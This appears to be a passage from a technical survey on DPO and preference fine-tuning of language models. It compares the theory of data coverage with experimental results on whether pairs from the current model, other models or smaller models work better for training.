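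"Every policy" includes one that always writes the reference model's least probable response, so the constant is one divided by that response's probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Their probabilities add up to at most one, so the least probable has a probability of about $10^{-470}$ or less, and the constant is at least about $10^{470}$. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) likewise calls uniform coverage of all prompts and responses extremely hard to achieve, because the number of responses grows exponentially with length.

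The main result for DPO assumes that the reference model wrote the responses in the data. Let $J$ be the RLHF objective, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of DPO's implicit reward on responses from the reference model, after adding the prompt-dependent term that DPO cancels. Then the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

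The coverage constant appears because DPO training makes the implicit reward accurate on responses that the reference model writes often, but the value of the final policy depends on the responses that this policy writes. If the final policy writes a response 100 times as often as the reference model did, an error on that response counts 100 times as much. With a typical reward error of 0.01, the bound is about 0.1 for a constant of 10, about 1 for a constant of 100, and too large to guarantee anything for a constant of $10^{470}$.

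Song and colleagues also prove that DPO needs global coverage. If the reference model gives some response a probability of exactly zero, DPO can return a policy whose implicit reward is almost perfect on the data but whose value is minus infinity. Suppose that the reference model can write only two of three responses, that beta is 0.1, and that the implicit rewards of both responses are 0.01 too low. Each response then has about 90.5% of the probability it should have, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The two errors don't affect the DPO loss, because they are equal and cancel in the margin. This is a stronger counterexample than the one by Xu and colleagues, which needed a badly wrong reward estimate.

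The counterexample doesn't strictly apply to a real language model, because softmax never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. The constant is then finite, but too large for the theorem's guarantee to be useful. DPO can still work on text, since an upper bound only limits how bad the result could be. But its successes must depend on something the bound leaves out, such as how well networks generalise from the responses they have seen.

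Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs the reference model to cover much less. Song and colleagues assume that the learned rewards stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, which clipping or normalising the scores can ensure. The KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference model then cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$, so the reference model only has to cover policies within that distance, a condition they call *local coverage*. The bound has the same form as for DPO, with the local constant replacing the global one, so it is never worse. The same argument does not work for DPO because its implicit reward is a log-ratio with no natural limit.

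The local constant can still be large. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a beta of 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 20, which allows a policy to write some response half the time even if the reference model is more than $10^{17}$ times less likely to write it. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the constant is reasonably small. A policy that maximises the RLHF objective exactly has a tighter limit, because reweighting by reward can multiply a response's probability by at most $e^{2R'/\beta}$, or about 485 million in this example, however long the response is.

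These theorems don't show that on-policy preference pairs are better, because "online" in Song and colleagues' paper means only that the policy writes responses during training so that the algorithm can score them and compute the KL penalty. The preference pairs stay fixed. Their method, HyPO, runs ordinary DPO on the old pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, HyPO achieved a win rate of 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% for DPO, and a KL divergence from the reference model of 49, against 69. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where they trained only the last four layers, HyPO's length-controlled win rate was 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO. Some of the benefit of sampling from the current model therefore seems to come from the penalty, which requires no new labels. But HyPO did worse than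 PPO at summarising, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

### How each round can improve the next

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses on-policy DPO. In each round, the current policy generates two responses to each prompt in a batch, an annotator labels the pairs, and DPO trains the policy on that batch alone. The original reference model stays in the loss throughout, because replacing it with the latest policy would apply the reward again in every round and eventually narrow the policy to a single answer.

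To make the analysis possible, Kim and colleagues describe each response by a fixed list of $d$ numbers, $\phi(x,y)$, and let training adjust only the weight of each number:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$$

A pair gives information only about features in which its two responses differ. If all sampled responses are equally formal, for example, we can't learn how much annotators value formality, however many labels we collect. The coverage constant therefore compares variation in features instead of probabilities. For every weighted combination of features, the variance among the best policy's responses must be at most $C$ times the variance among the sampled responses. This constant never exceeds the largest probability ratio, and it can be much smaller because labels on sampled responses also give information about unsampled responses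 with similar features.

Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage constant among policies whose weights are within a distance $r$ of the best policy's, which is at most $e^{2r}$. If the starting model may be as far as $R$ from the best policy, then any learning algorithm, including DPO, needs at least about $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs sampled from the starting model to guarantee an error of $\varepsilon$, leaving out factors that depend on the number of features. The bound applies to every algorithm because it follows from how little information the labels contain. Kim and colleagues prove this worst-case result with a single prompt and a starting model that rarely produces the most informative responses.

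The slow rate in the lower bound comes from never updating the model that writes the responses, whichever model that is, so the bound isn't an argument against using responses from other models. If a different language model wrote the responses, its own coverage constant would replace $C(R)$. Training on responses from a model that often writes the kind of response the best policy would give could therefore need fewer pairs than training on the starting model's.

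On-policy DPO does update it, and Kim and colleagues call the resulting benefit *coverage improvement*. They prove that if the policy is within a distance $r_k$ of the best one before a round with $n$ pairs, then with high probability its distance afterwards satisfies, apart from constants and logarithms,

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

A policy that is closer to the target covers it better, so the next batch contains more information, which brings the policy closer still. The table works this out for a starting distance of 5 and 5,500 pairs per round, using the worst possible coverage, $e^{2r}$, and setting all other constants to one:

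| Round | Distance before | Coverage constant | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,000 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 55 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.015 |

The three rounds use 16,500 pairs. The same number of pairs from the starting model would leave a distance of about 1.2, and reaching 0.015 would take nearly 100 million of them. Most of the improvement comes from the first update, which reduces the coverage constant from 22,000 to 55. After the third round, coverage is almost perfect, and further rounds of the same size hardly help because the noise in 5,500 labels keeps the distance from falling below about 0.013.

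The full theorem says that once the batch size exceeds a threshold proportional to $C(R)$, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor in every round until it reaches the limit set by label noise. This is what Kim and colleagues mean by exponential convergence. Leaving out logarithmic factors and the number of features, the total numbers of pairs needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ compare as follows:

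$$\text{fixed samples: } \frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{on-policy rounds: } \max\!\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C(R)\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

High accuracy still requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in both cases, but with on-policy sampling this number is no longer multiplied by the coverage constant.

On-policy sampling still requires a decent starting model. With 500 pairs per round instead of 5,500, the formula gives a distance of 6.6 after the first round, up from 5 at the start, so the theorem guarantees no progress. In the sampling example, a response with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly be absent from the first 1,000 pairs, and unless similar responses turned up, the model would have no data from which to learn to produce it in later rounds. Kim and colleagues point to earlier proofs that, in the worst case, any learner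 that samples from the starting model, online or offline, needs about as many samples as the coverage constant.

The analysis also suggests how to divide a labelling budget. The batch size needed for a given relative improvement is proportional to $C(r)/r^2$. This ratio is large when the policy is far from the target, because coverage is poor, and when it is very close, because noisy labels make small differences hard to detect. If coverage improves quickly enough as the policy gets closer, the developer can use a large first batch, smaller batches in the middle and a large final batch. The total number of labels is then about the number in the first and last batches combined.

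### Designing the data to need fewer rounds

If fixed data is inefficient because its coverage is poor, a developer could also choose fixed data with good coverage. Kim and colleagues do this with a method from experimental statistics, the *G-optimal design*, which spreads measurements to minimise the largest uncertainty in any prediction. A researcher measuring the slope of a straight line, for example, learns most from readings at the two ends. For preference data, the design selects responses with widely different features and sets how often each prompt appears. It depends only on the features, so the developer can compute it before training.

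The method has two rounds. In each, half of the batch comes from the current policy and half from the design. The designed half of the first batch makes the first estimate fairly accurate for every combination of features, so the updated policy covers the target well. The second batch then samples from that policy and refines the estimate where the best policy's responses vary. The required batch size is about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$, with no coverage constant. Well-designed data can therefore replace most of the repeated sampling, but half of the second batch still comes from the updated model.

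Xiong and colleagues instead deal with poor coverage by changing the algorithm. When the dataset is fixed, they estimate rewards conservatively ("pessimism") so that the policy doesn't favour responses that the data barely covers. When new labels are available, they add a second policy that explores alternatives to the main one. According to Kim and colleagues, this exploring version needs batches of a similar size to their own method's, but the number of rounds grows with $d$, and it has to compute a new exploration policy each round.

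A G-optimal design would be hard to compute for a language model because it requires features known in advance and a search over all possible responses to every prompt. Kim and colleagues leave open whether one can avoid considering every prompt. A design based on features alone could also select responses that are informative in theory but impossible for annotators to compare sensibly, such as nonsense with extreme feature values. A developer could approximate the idea by collecting deliberately varied responses from several models, but the theorem doesn't cover this approximation.

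### What the theorems assume

The largest simplification is treating the features as fixed. In Kim and colleagues' model, the DPO loss has a single minimum that standard methods can find, and the weights must stay within a set distance of the starting model. Neither is true of a neural network, whose features also change during training. Several failures in real DPO runs arise during gradient descent or depend on changing hidden states. A theory that assumes fixed features and starts from the exact minimum of the loss therefore can't predict how often on-policy sampling would prevent them. Song and colleagues also leave out optimisation and assume that training has made the rewards accurate on the reference model's responses.

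The theorem can't be used to choose a batch size because its constants are too large. With beta at about $1/R$, as the comparison of pair counts assumes, the error bound contains a factor of about 2,800 multiplied by at least the square of the number of features. The bound can explain why updating the sampler helps, but the thousands of pairs in the worked example are only an illustration. On-policy DPO did better than off-policy DPO in Kim and colleagues' experiments, but an experiment on a neural network can't confirm the rate they proved for linear models.

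Both papers also assume that a good target policy exists and that the labels identify it. Kim and colleagues assume *realisability*, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces the best policy exactly. If none does, an error remains that more data cannot remove. They also assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so annotators may disagree and pick the worse response, but only as often as the model predicts from the true rewards. A judge model biased towards long answers systematically violates this assumption. Kim and colleagues note that training then converges to the judge's preferences, and better coverage would only help the policy learn the judge's bias sooner.

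## Do pairs from the current model give better results in experiments?

In theory, sampling from the current model helps only if that model already writes a good response now and then. Similarly, in experiments, on-policy pairs often work better for models that already follow instructions well, while weaker models tend to learn more from other models' responses. Some experiments change both the judge and the model that writes the responses, so either change could explain a gain.

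### Early experiments

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, investigated why earlier papers disagreed about the value of on-policy sampling. They compared training methods on toy problems, synthetic language tasks and two public preference datasets. On-policy sampling generally helped when the reference model rarely wrote the best responses, but imitating good recorded responses could be enough if the model already wrote them often.

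A reward model trained on the original preference data scored the new samples, so the on-policy runs used no additional human judgements. Tajwar and colleagues call it surprising that these runs still did better. Methods that push rejected responses down, as DPO does, also beat pure imitation, and combining them with on-policy sampling helped further. Pure imitation pushes up the probability of all good responses at once, while the other methods quickly concentrate probability on some of them.

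Xu and colleagues tested repeated rounds of DPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset whose pairs have separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that they had fine-tuned on the dataset's safe responses. In each round, the latest model wrote new responses, a learned reward model labelled them, and DPO used the latest model as its reference. The table gives the share of responses that an evaluation model considered safe, and a helpfulness score relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset:

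| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the dataset's pairs, without prior SFT on safe responses | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO on the dataset's pairs, after that SFT | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, keeping only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| On-policy DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
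| PPO, after the same SFT | 99.6% | +4.47 |

The rise from 55.4% to 99.9% overstates the effect of fresh samples, because the lower figure comes from a different starting model. From the same starting model, the first on-policy round reached 86.7%, against 71.8% for the dataset's own pairs. But this round changed both the responses and the source of the labels, so we can't tell which mattered. Removing pairs with two safe or two unsafe responses raised the off-policy result to 95.8%, which suggests that cleaner comparisons could explain much of the first round's gain. Later rounds raised the figure further, but the model remained much less helpful than the one trained with PPO.

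DPO performed poorly on programming problems even with samples from the current model and nearly perfect labels from test cases. On the introductory problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on-policy DPO lowered the success rate of a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model from 38.6% to 34.2%, while PPO raised it to 44.4%. However, not all of the pairs were fully on-policy, because Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response when none of the model's five attempts at a problem was correct.

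### The same judge for both kinds of pairs

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, used the same judge for on-policy and off-policy pairs. They trained three models that differ in size and prior training. Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on human preferences. The 7-billion-parameter Zephyr had gone through only SFT, and the researchers gave the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 similar SFT themselves.

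All pairs used the roughly 61,000 prompts in UltraFeedback. The off-policy pairs contained the dataset's own responses, which came from a range of other models. The on-policy pairs contained two samples from the current model. PairRM, a small model that compares two responses, labelled all the pairs. Each model went through two rounds of training, with every possible order of the two kinds of pairs.

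The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 before each round and the change, in points, after training on each kind of pair. The last column shows how often PairRM ranked the current model's responses above UltraFeedback's.

| Model before the round | Win rate | Off-policy pairs | On-policy pairs | Current model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, at the start | 24.6% | +3.14 | +9.45 | 62% |
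| Llama-3, after an off-policy round | 27.7% | +0.10 | +12.84 | 66% |
| Llama-3, after an on-policy round | 34.0% | +2.32 | +10.48 | 69% |
| Zephyr, at the start | 8.1% | +12.65 | +5.58 | 40% |
| Zephyr, after an off-policy round | 20.8% | +3.00 | +12.51 | 66% |
| Zephyr, after an on-policy round | 13.7% | +8.52 | +5.46 | 58% |
| Phi-2, at the start | 5.8% | +0.16 | −1.60 | 23% |
| Phi-2, after an off-policy round | 6.0% | +0.47 | −1.05 | 25% |
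| Phi-2, after an on-policy round | 4.2% | +1.52 | +1.34 | 23% |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own responses. Zephyr gained more from other models' responses at first, but after one round of training on them, it gained four times as much from its own. Zephyr therefore finished at 33.3% after an off-policy round followed by an on-policy one, but at 22.2% after the reverse.

The evidence from Phi-2 is weaker. With 805 instructions, a win rate near 5% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so most of the changes in Phi-2's win rate could be noise. But off-policy pairs did better from all three of its starting points. The same was true when Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, although Pythia's win rate never rose above 3%.

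The two kinds of pairs were not fully comparable, even though one judge labelled them all. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, scored by GPT-4, and the version used here pairs the best of the four with one of the others chosen at random. Each on-policy pair was two ordinary samples. This selection favoured the off-policy pairs, which makes the result for Llama-3 more impressive and the one for Zephyr less so. Zephyr's answers also grew longer, from an average of 824 characters at the start to 1,903 after off-policy training and 1,278 after on-policy training. The length correction is imperfect, so part of Zephyr's early gain may come from writing longer answers.

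These results seem to contradict Tajwar and colleagues, who found on-policy sampling most useful when the reference model rarely writes the best responses. But in their usual setup, the fixed pairs also come from the reference model, so those pairs rarely contain the best responses either. UltraFeedback contains responses from stronger models, and a weak model could not produce similar ones in a single round of sampling.

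### Does training have two stages?

Sun and colleagues explain their results by dividing training into two stages. In the *preference injection* stage, the model writes few responses that the judge likes, and varied pairs help it most. In the *preference fine-tuning* stage, the model already writes fairly good responses and benefits more from high-quality pairs.

To test this explanation, they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write a third set of pairs for Zephyr. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr but, like on-policy pairs, came from a single model. The prompts and the judge stayed the same.

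| Writer of the pairs | Zephyr's gain at the start | Zephyr's gain after an off-policy round |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's various models | +12.65 | +3.00 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +5.41 | +8.55 |
| Zephyr itself | +5.58 | +12.51 |

At the start, Llama-3's pairs helped Zephyr about as much as Zephyr's own did, so it made little difference whether the pairs came from the model being trained. Llama-3's pairs helped less than UltraFeedback's, even though GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random Llama-3 response to UltraFeedback's chosen response 59% of the time. Low quality therefore can't explain the difference, which makes this result the best evidence that variety helps a weak model. In the second round, Zephyr's own pairs gave a length-corrected win rate four points higher than Llama-3's did, but the uncorrected win rates were almost equal, at 36.9% and 37.0%.

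The evidence on variety is less convincing because Sun and colleagues measured variety as the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses in a pair. By this measure, two completely different answers have no variety if they are equally probable, while a short answer and a longer version of it may have a lot. UltraFeedback's pairs also come from different models and probably have larger quality gaps than two samples from one model. The larger gap could explain Zephyr's early gain just as well.

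Sun and colleagues also propose a test of which stage a model is in. For each prompt, the judge compares each of two responses from the current model with each of two from the existing dataset, making four comparisons. If the current model's responses win more than half, the developer should use on-policy pairs for training. The test used 2,000 prompts and an estimated 3.2% of the resources needed for one pass through the training data.

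The argument for the test starts from an ideal distribution in which the more probable of two responses is always the one that the judge prefers. The better source of pairs is the one whose own probabilities rank responses most like this ideal. Sun and colleagues then assume that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than the other's, so agreement with the judge is simply the share of comparisons that a source wins. The last column of the earlier table shows this share for the current model. (The paper's caption describes it as the other source's share, but the numbers fit the algorithm only this way round.)

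The test picked the better kind of pair for eight of the nine starting points in that table, and for all six with Qwen and Pythia. It was wrong only for Zephyr after an on-policy round, where the current model's responses won 58% of comparisons but off-policy pairs helped more. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the on-policy responses only 46% of the time, so a better judge might have prevented the error. Sun and colleagues also tried the test with SLiC-HF, another preference loss. In one of those runs, the test favoured on-policy pairs for a Llama-3 model, whose win rate then fell from 28.9% to 12.7%.

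A much simpler rule, using on-policy pairs whenever the model's win rate is above 17%, does even better and gives the right answer in all 15 DPO comparisons. The comparison isn't fair, because the threshold was chosen after looking at the results. But the rule's success means that the data can't show whether there are two separate stages or a gradual shift as models improve. The test also measures only quality, although variety is supposed to matter most in the first stage. PairRM preferred Llama-3's responses to UltraFeedback's 62% of the time, yet UltraFeedback's pairs were far better for Zephyr at the start. The test is therefore an easy way to choose between the current model's responses and an existing dataset, but not a reliable way to choose between two off-policy datasets.

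### Mixing on-policy and off-policy pairs

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, also used a single judge, a 27-billion-parameter reward model, for both kinds of pairs. For each on-policy pair, they took the best and the worst of several samples from the starting model. They also trained on a mixture that drew from the two sources with equal probability. All runs used the same number of pairs and one pass through the data. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with prompts from UltraFeedback and from HelpSteer2, another public preference dataset:

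| Starting model and prompts | Start | Off-policy | On-policy | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback | 8.5% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT, HelpSteer2 | 8.5% | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 24.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.4% | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

Scores for on-policy and off-policy pairs never differed by more than a point, and the mixture of the two always scored highest. The average improvement of 6.03 points given in the abstract matches the results for the Tulu model alone. Averaged over both models, the mixture's lead is about 4.5 points. The mixture also beat HyPO, which reached 18.1% with the Tulu model and 27.9% with Llama-3.1 on UltraFeedback. For these models, labelled on-policy pairs therefore improved results more than HyPO's KL penalty on unlabelled samples.

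The near-tie for Llama-3.1 is hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' results for Llama-3. On UltraFeedback, the two models started from almost the same win rate. Off-policy pairs added 3.5 points for Llama-3.1 and 3.1 for Llama-3, but on-policy pairs added 2.9 points for Llama-3.1 and 9.5 for Llama-3. The experiments used different judges, different numbers of samples per prompt and different versions of the model, and neither paper tests which of these matters. An advantage for on-policy pairs in one setup may therefore disappear in another, even with very similar models.

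Overall scores can also hide differences between tasks. When Li and Khashabi split the AlpacaEval results for Llama-3.1 by type of request, on-policy pairs scored 5.7 points higher on mathematics and 7.0 higher on coding, while off-policy pairs scored 2.9 points higher on creative writing and 3.3 higher on personal recommendations. Answer length didn't explain the pattern. Li and Khashabi suggest that on-policy pairs help when answers are objectively right or wrong, and off-policy pairs when many different answers are good. But a category with 100 instructions would have a standard error of four or five points, and the scores come from GPT-4 Turbo's preferences rather than from checking the answers.

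A small share of on-policy responses can be enough to improve results. Pan and colleagues trained the same Tulu model on UltraFeedback and mixed in rejected responses that the model had written itself. Raising the on-policy share from zero to 10% increased the length-controlled win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. A share of 20% was no better in either case. All figures are averages over three runs. With good chosen responses, accuracy on grade-school mathematics also rose, from 80.8% to 82.2%, but the TruthfulQA score fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

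Only the rejected responses were on-policy here, so the model had no new good examples to learn from. The gain fits the theory of squeezing, which predicts that DPO can lower the probability of the model's own responses more safely than that of responses it was already unlikely to give. But Pan and colleagues did not measure squeezing, and the on-policy responses may also have changed the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses.

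They also analyse the case in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes every rejected response. If beta is small, the DPO weight stays close to 0.5 for all pairs, so the average push on the rejected responses is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = 0$$

The sum is always one, so its gradient is zero and the pushes cancel on average. This leaves SFT on the chosen responses, with a weak KL penalty. In their experiment on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for further SFT on the same chosen responses. The cancellation is exact only if the samples come from the current weights, so it weakens as the weights change after sampling.

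### How old can the samples be?

Generating new responses after every update takes a lot of compute. *Semi-online* DPO reduces this by copying the policy's latest weights to the generator only periodically. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the number of steps between copies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Even in the offline runs, the responses came from the starting model, so the runs differed in how old the samples were, not in which model family produced them.

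For mathematics, a program checked each final answer. The chosen response was a random correct solution and the rejected one a random incorrect solution, and training skipped problems for which the model had produced only one kind. For general requests, a reward model picked the best and worst of several responses to each of 1,000 real user prompts. The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and the score on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge:

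| Generator updated | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Never | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | unstable | unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4 |

In mathematics, updating the generator every 100 steps worked as well as updating it after every step, and both scored about five points higher on Math500 than never updating it, with standard errors between 1.2 and 1.6 points. This is the clearest evidence that it matters which model writes the responses, apart from how they are judged, because the same program checked the answers in every run. However, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model together with the generator in some runs, which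 could account for part of the gain. When the reference model was not updated, responses in the mathematics runs were more likely to become very short and less accurate.

Training on general requests required fresher samples. It was too unstable when the generator was 100 steps behind, which is about three passes through the 1,000 prompts. Updating the generator every 10 steps was nearly as good as updating it every step according to GPT-4 Turbo, but GPT-4o gave it a clearly lower score on Arena-Hard. The gains on AlpacaEval may be inflated because responses grew longer during training, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the reward model scoring longer responses higher. To limit the effect, they chose the final checkpoint by reward adjusted for length.

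The mathematics runs with regularly updated samples also showed little likelihood displacement, as the log-probability of the chosen responses did not fall substantially. Adding an SFT term to the loss brought no benefit. However, the model's next-token probabilities became much more concentrated on a few options, making its output less varied, and penalising this concentration did not reliably prevent it.

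Reinforcement-learning methods need fresh samples for a different reason. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, and its update assumes that the current policy, or a very similar one, generated them. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for GRPO and two related methods as the number of updates per batch of samples rose from 4 to 16. But after 16 updates, between 80% and 95% of the old tokens still passed the paper's test for matching the current policy. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) uses a modified version of GRPO that generates new samples only four times in 4,096 updates. DPO's loss makes no assumption about where the responses came from, so these limits on reusing samples don't directly apply to it.

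## Can pairs from stronger or weaker models work as well?

Developers often pair a stronger model's response with the policy's own, or take both responses from models weaker than the policy and mark the larger model's as chosen. A developer who trusts the larger model doesn't need a judge to label such pairs. In some experiments, these pairs improved a model as much as data from far stronger generators did. But if one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, DPO can lower its loss by learning to tell the two models' responses apart, even if the answers don't improve.

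### A stronger model's response against the policy's own

*Distillation* trains a smaller model on a larger model's output. The preference version uses the larger model's response as the chosen one and the smaller model's own response as the rejected one. This assumes that a model learns most from its own mistakes.

Pan and colleagues proved that if the policy writes new rejected responses throughout training, the pushes on them cancel on average and DPO comes close to SFT on the chosen responses. For example, suppose again that each response has its own score, and that one response has a probability of 0.2. The policy writes this response 20% of the time, and each time a unit step lowers its score by 0.8. The other 80% of the time, the policy writes something else, and the step raises the score by 0.2. The losses and gains both average 0.16, so they cancel.

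The weak KL penalty that remains alongside the push on the chosen responses comes from the weight DPO gives each pair. If a rejected response has become more probable than it was under the reference model, the pair's implicit margin is smaller, so DPO gives the pair more weight and pushes harder against that response. With a beta of 0.1, the penalty counts one twentieth as much as the SFT loss.

The experiments fit the theorem fairly well. Pan and colleagues compared scores on five benchmarks, using two datasets. DPO was slightly ahead in nine of the ten comparisons, but the scores were within a point of each other in all except the length-controlled win rate on UltraFeedback, where DPO led by 1.8 points. Adding the policy's own responses therefore seems to have helped a little, but most of the improvement came from the stronger responses.

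The cancellation no longer holds if the developer keeps only the policy's failures. Suppose that the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, and let $g_{\text{right}}$ and $g_{\text{wrong}}$ be the average gradients of the log-probability of its correct and its wrong solutions. The two have to balance:

$$p\,g_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,g_{\text{wrong}} = 0$$

Lowering the probability of wrong solutions is then equivalent to raising the probability of the policy's correct ones, so rejecting verified failures ought to teach the policy something that SFT on the chosen responses doesn't. But Cai, Zhu and colleagues (*Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, 2026) tested this kind of data and found that the policy's own failures worked less well as rejected responses than smaller models' failures did, and often less well than using no rejected responses at all.

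They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write programs. Each model first went through SFT on about 76,000 GPT-4o solutions that had passed unit tests. DPO then used 24,248 other problems, with a tested GPT-4o solution as the chosen response and a program that failed at least one test as the rejected one. Only the writer of the failed programs changed between runs. It was a smaller, unmodified Qwen model, the policy's original version from before the SFT, or the policy as it was after the SFT. A control run continued SFT on the chosen solutions alone. The table shows the average success rate over four sampled programs for each of 5,000 new problems:

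| Policy | Before DPO | More SFT | Failures from smaller models | Failures from the original version | Failures from the policy itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6% | 56.3% | 57.4–58.5% | 54.6% | 52.7% |
| 14B | 60.2% | 60.9% | 61.6–62.6% | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| 32B | 62.9% | 64.5% | 64.7–65.5% | 63.9% | 63.1% |
| 72B | 65.2% | 65.0% | 66.7–67.5% | 65.9% | 65.1% |

Rejected responses from a smaller Qwen model worked better than both versions of the policy's own failures in all 18 combinations of policy and smaller model. Even the 0.5-billion-parameter model produced better rejected responses for the 72-billion-parameter policy than the policy did, using about 1% of the estimated compute. Small Llama models worked too, so the smaller model doesn't have to belong to the policy's family.

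The advantage is less clear on other measures. When the 72-billion-parameter policy writes only its most likely program, it solves between 68.1% and 68.6% of the problems after training with smaller models' failures, and 68.0% or 68.3% after training with its own. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the policy scored slightly lower with failures from three of the four smaller Qwen models than with its own. Cai and colleagues collected all failures once, before DPO began. The balance between right and wrong solutions holds only for fresh samples, so newly written failures might have done better.

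### Why might a smaller model's mistakes be more useful?

DPO learns from the difference between two responses, and a capable model's failures often differ little from a correct answer. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a function that should return the largest number in a list. The correct program is `max(xs)`. A weak model might write `min(xs)`, and from that pair the policy learns to pick the largest number. A stronger model might write `max(0, max(xs))`, which fails only if every number is negative. Both programs now pick the largest number, so the updates for this shared feature cancel, and the policy learns only to leave out the zero.

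This doesn't settle which pair is better. A policy that already picks the largest number has more to learn from the near miss. In the model that Cai and colleagues analyse, the answer depends on two properties of the rejected responses. Let $a$ be how far they move training along the direction that improves the task, counting movement either way, and let $c$ be the share of this movement that goes the wrong way. Compared with some other source of rejected responses, the gain in task performance after $H$ training steps is at least

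$$K_H\, a\,(1-2c) - E_H$$

Here $K_H$ grows with the total size of the steps and $E_H$ with its square, so the guarantee is useful only for short training. If 30% of the movement goes the wrong way, it cancels another 30%, leaving 40%. Nobody can measure $a$ or $c$ directly in a language model, so the bound doesn't predict which source will work better, but it did suggest three experiments.

One experiment mixed failures from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with those of the original 14-billion-parameter policy. The success rate rose from 59.7% with no Llama failures to 61.6% when they made up a quarter of the mix, 62.0% at half, 62.7% at three quarters and 63.3% when all the failures came from Llama. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model produced the same pattern. In Li and Khashabi's experiments, by contrast, a mixture of on-policy and off-policy pairs did better than either kind alone. They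 mixed complete pairs, so the chosen responses changed too, whereas here GPT-4o wrote all the chosen responses.

Another experiment broke the link between the problem and the failed program. Cai and colleagues moved failed programs to other problems, renaming the main function to fit, and in a further version also shuffled the pieces of code within each program until it no longer ran. They compared both with random text of the same length:

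| Rejected response | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (more SFT) | 56.3% | 60.9% | 64.5% | 65.0% |
| Random text | 57.4% | 60.9% | 64.5% | 65.2% |
| Failed program for another problem, shuffled | 57.9% | 61.7% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Failed program for another problem | 58.6% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 66.4% |
| Failed program for the same problem | 58.5% | 62.6% | 65.5% | 67.5% |

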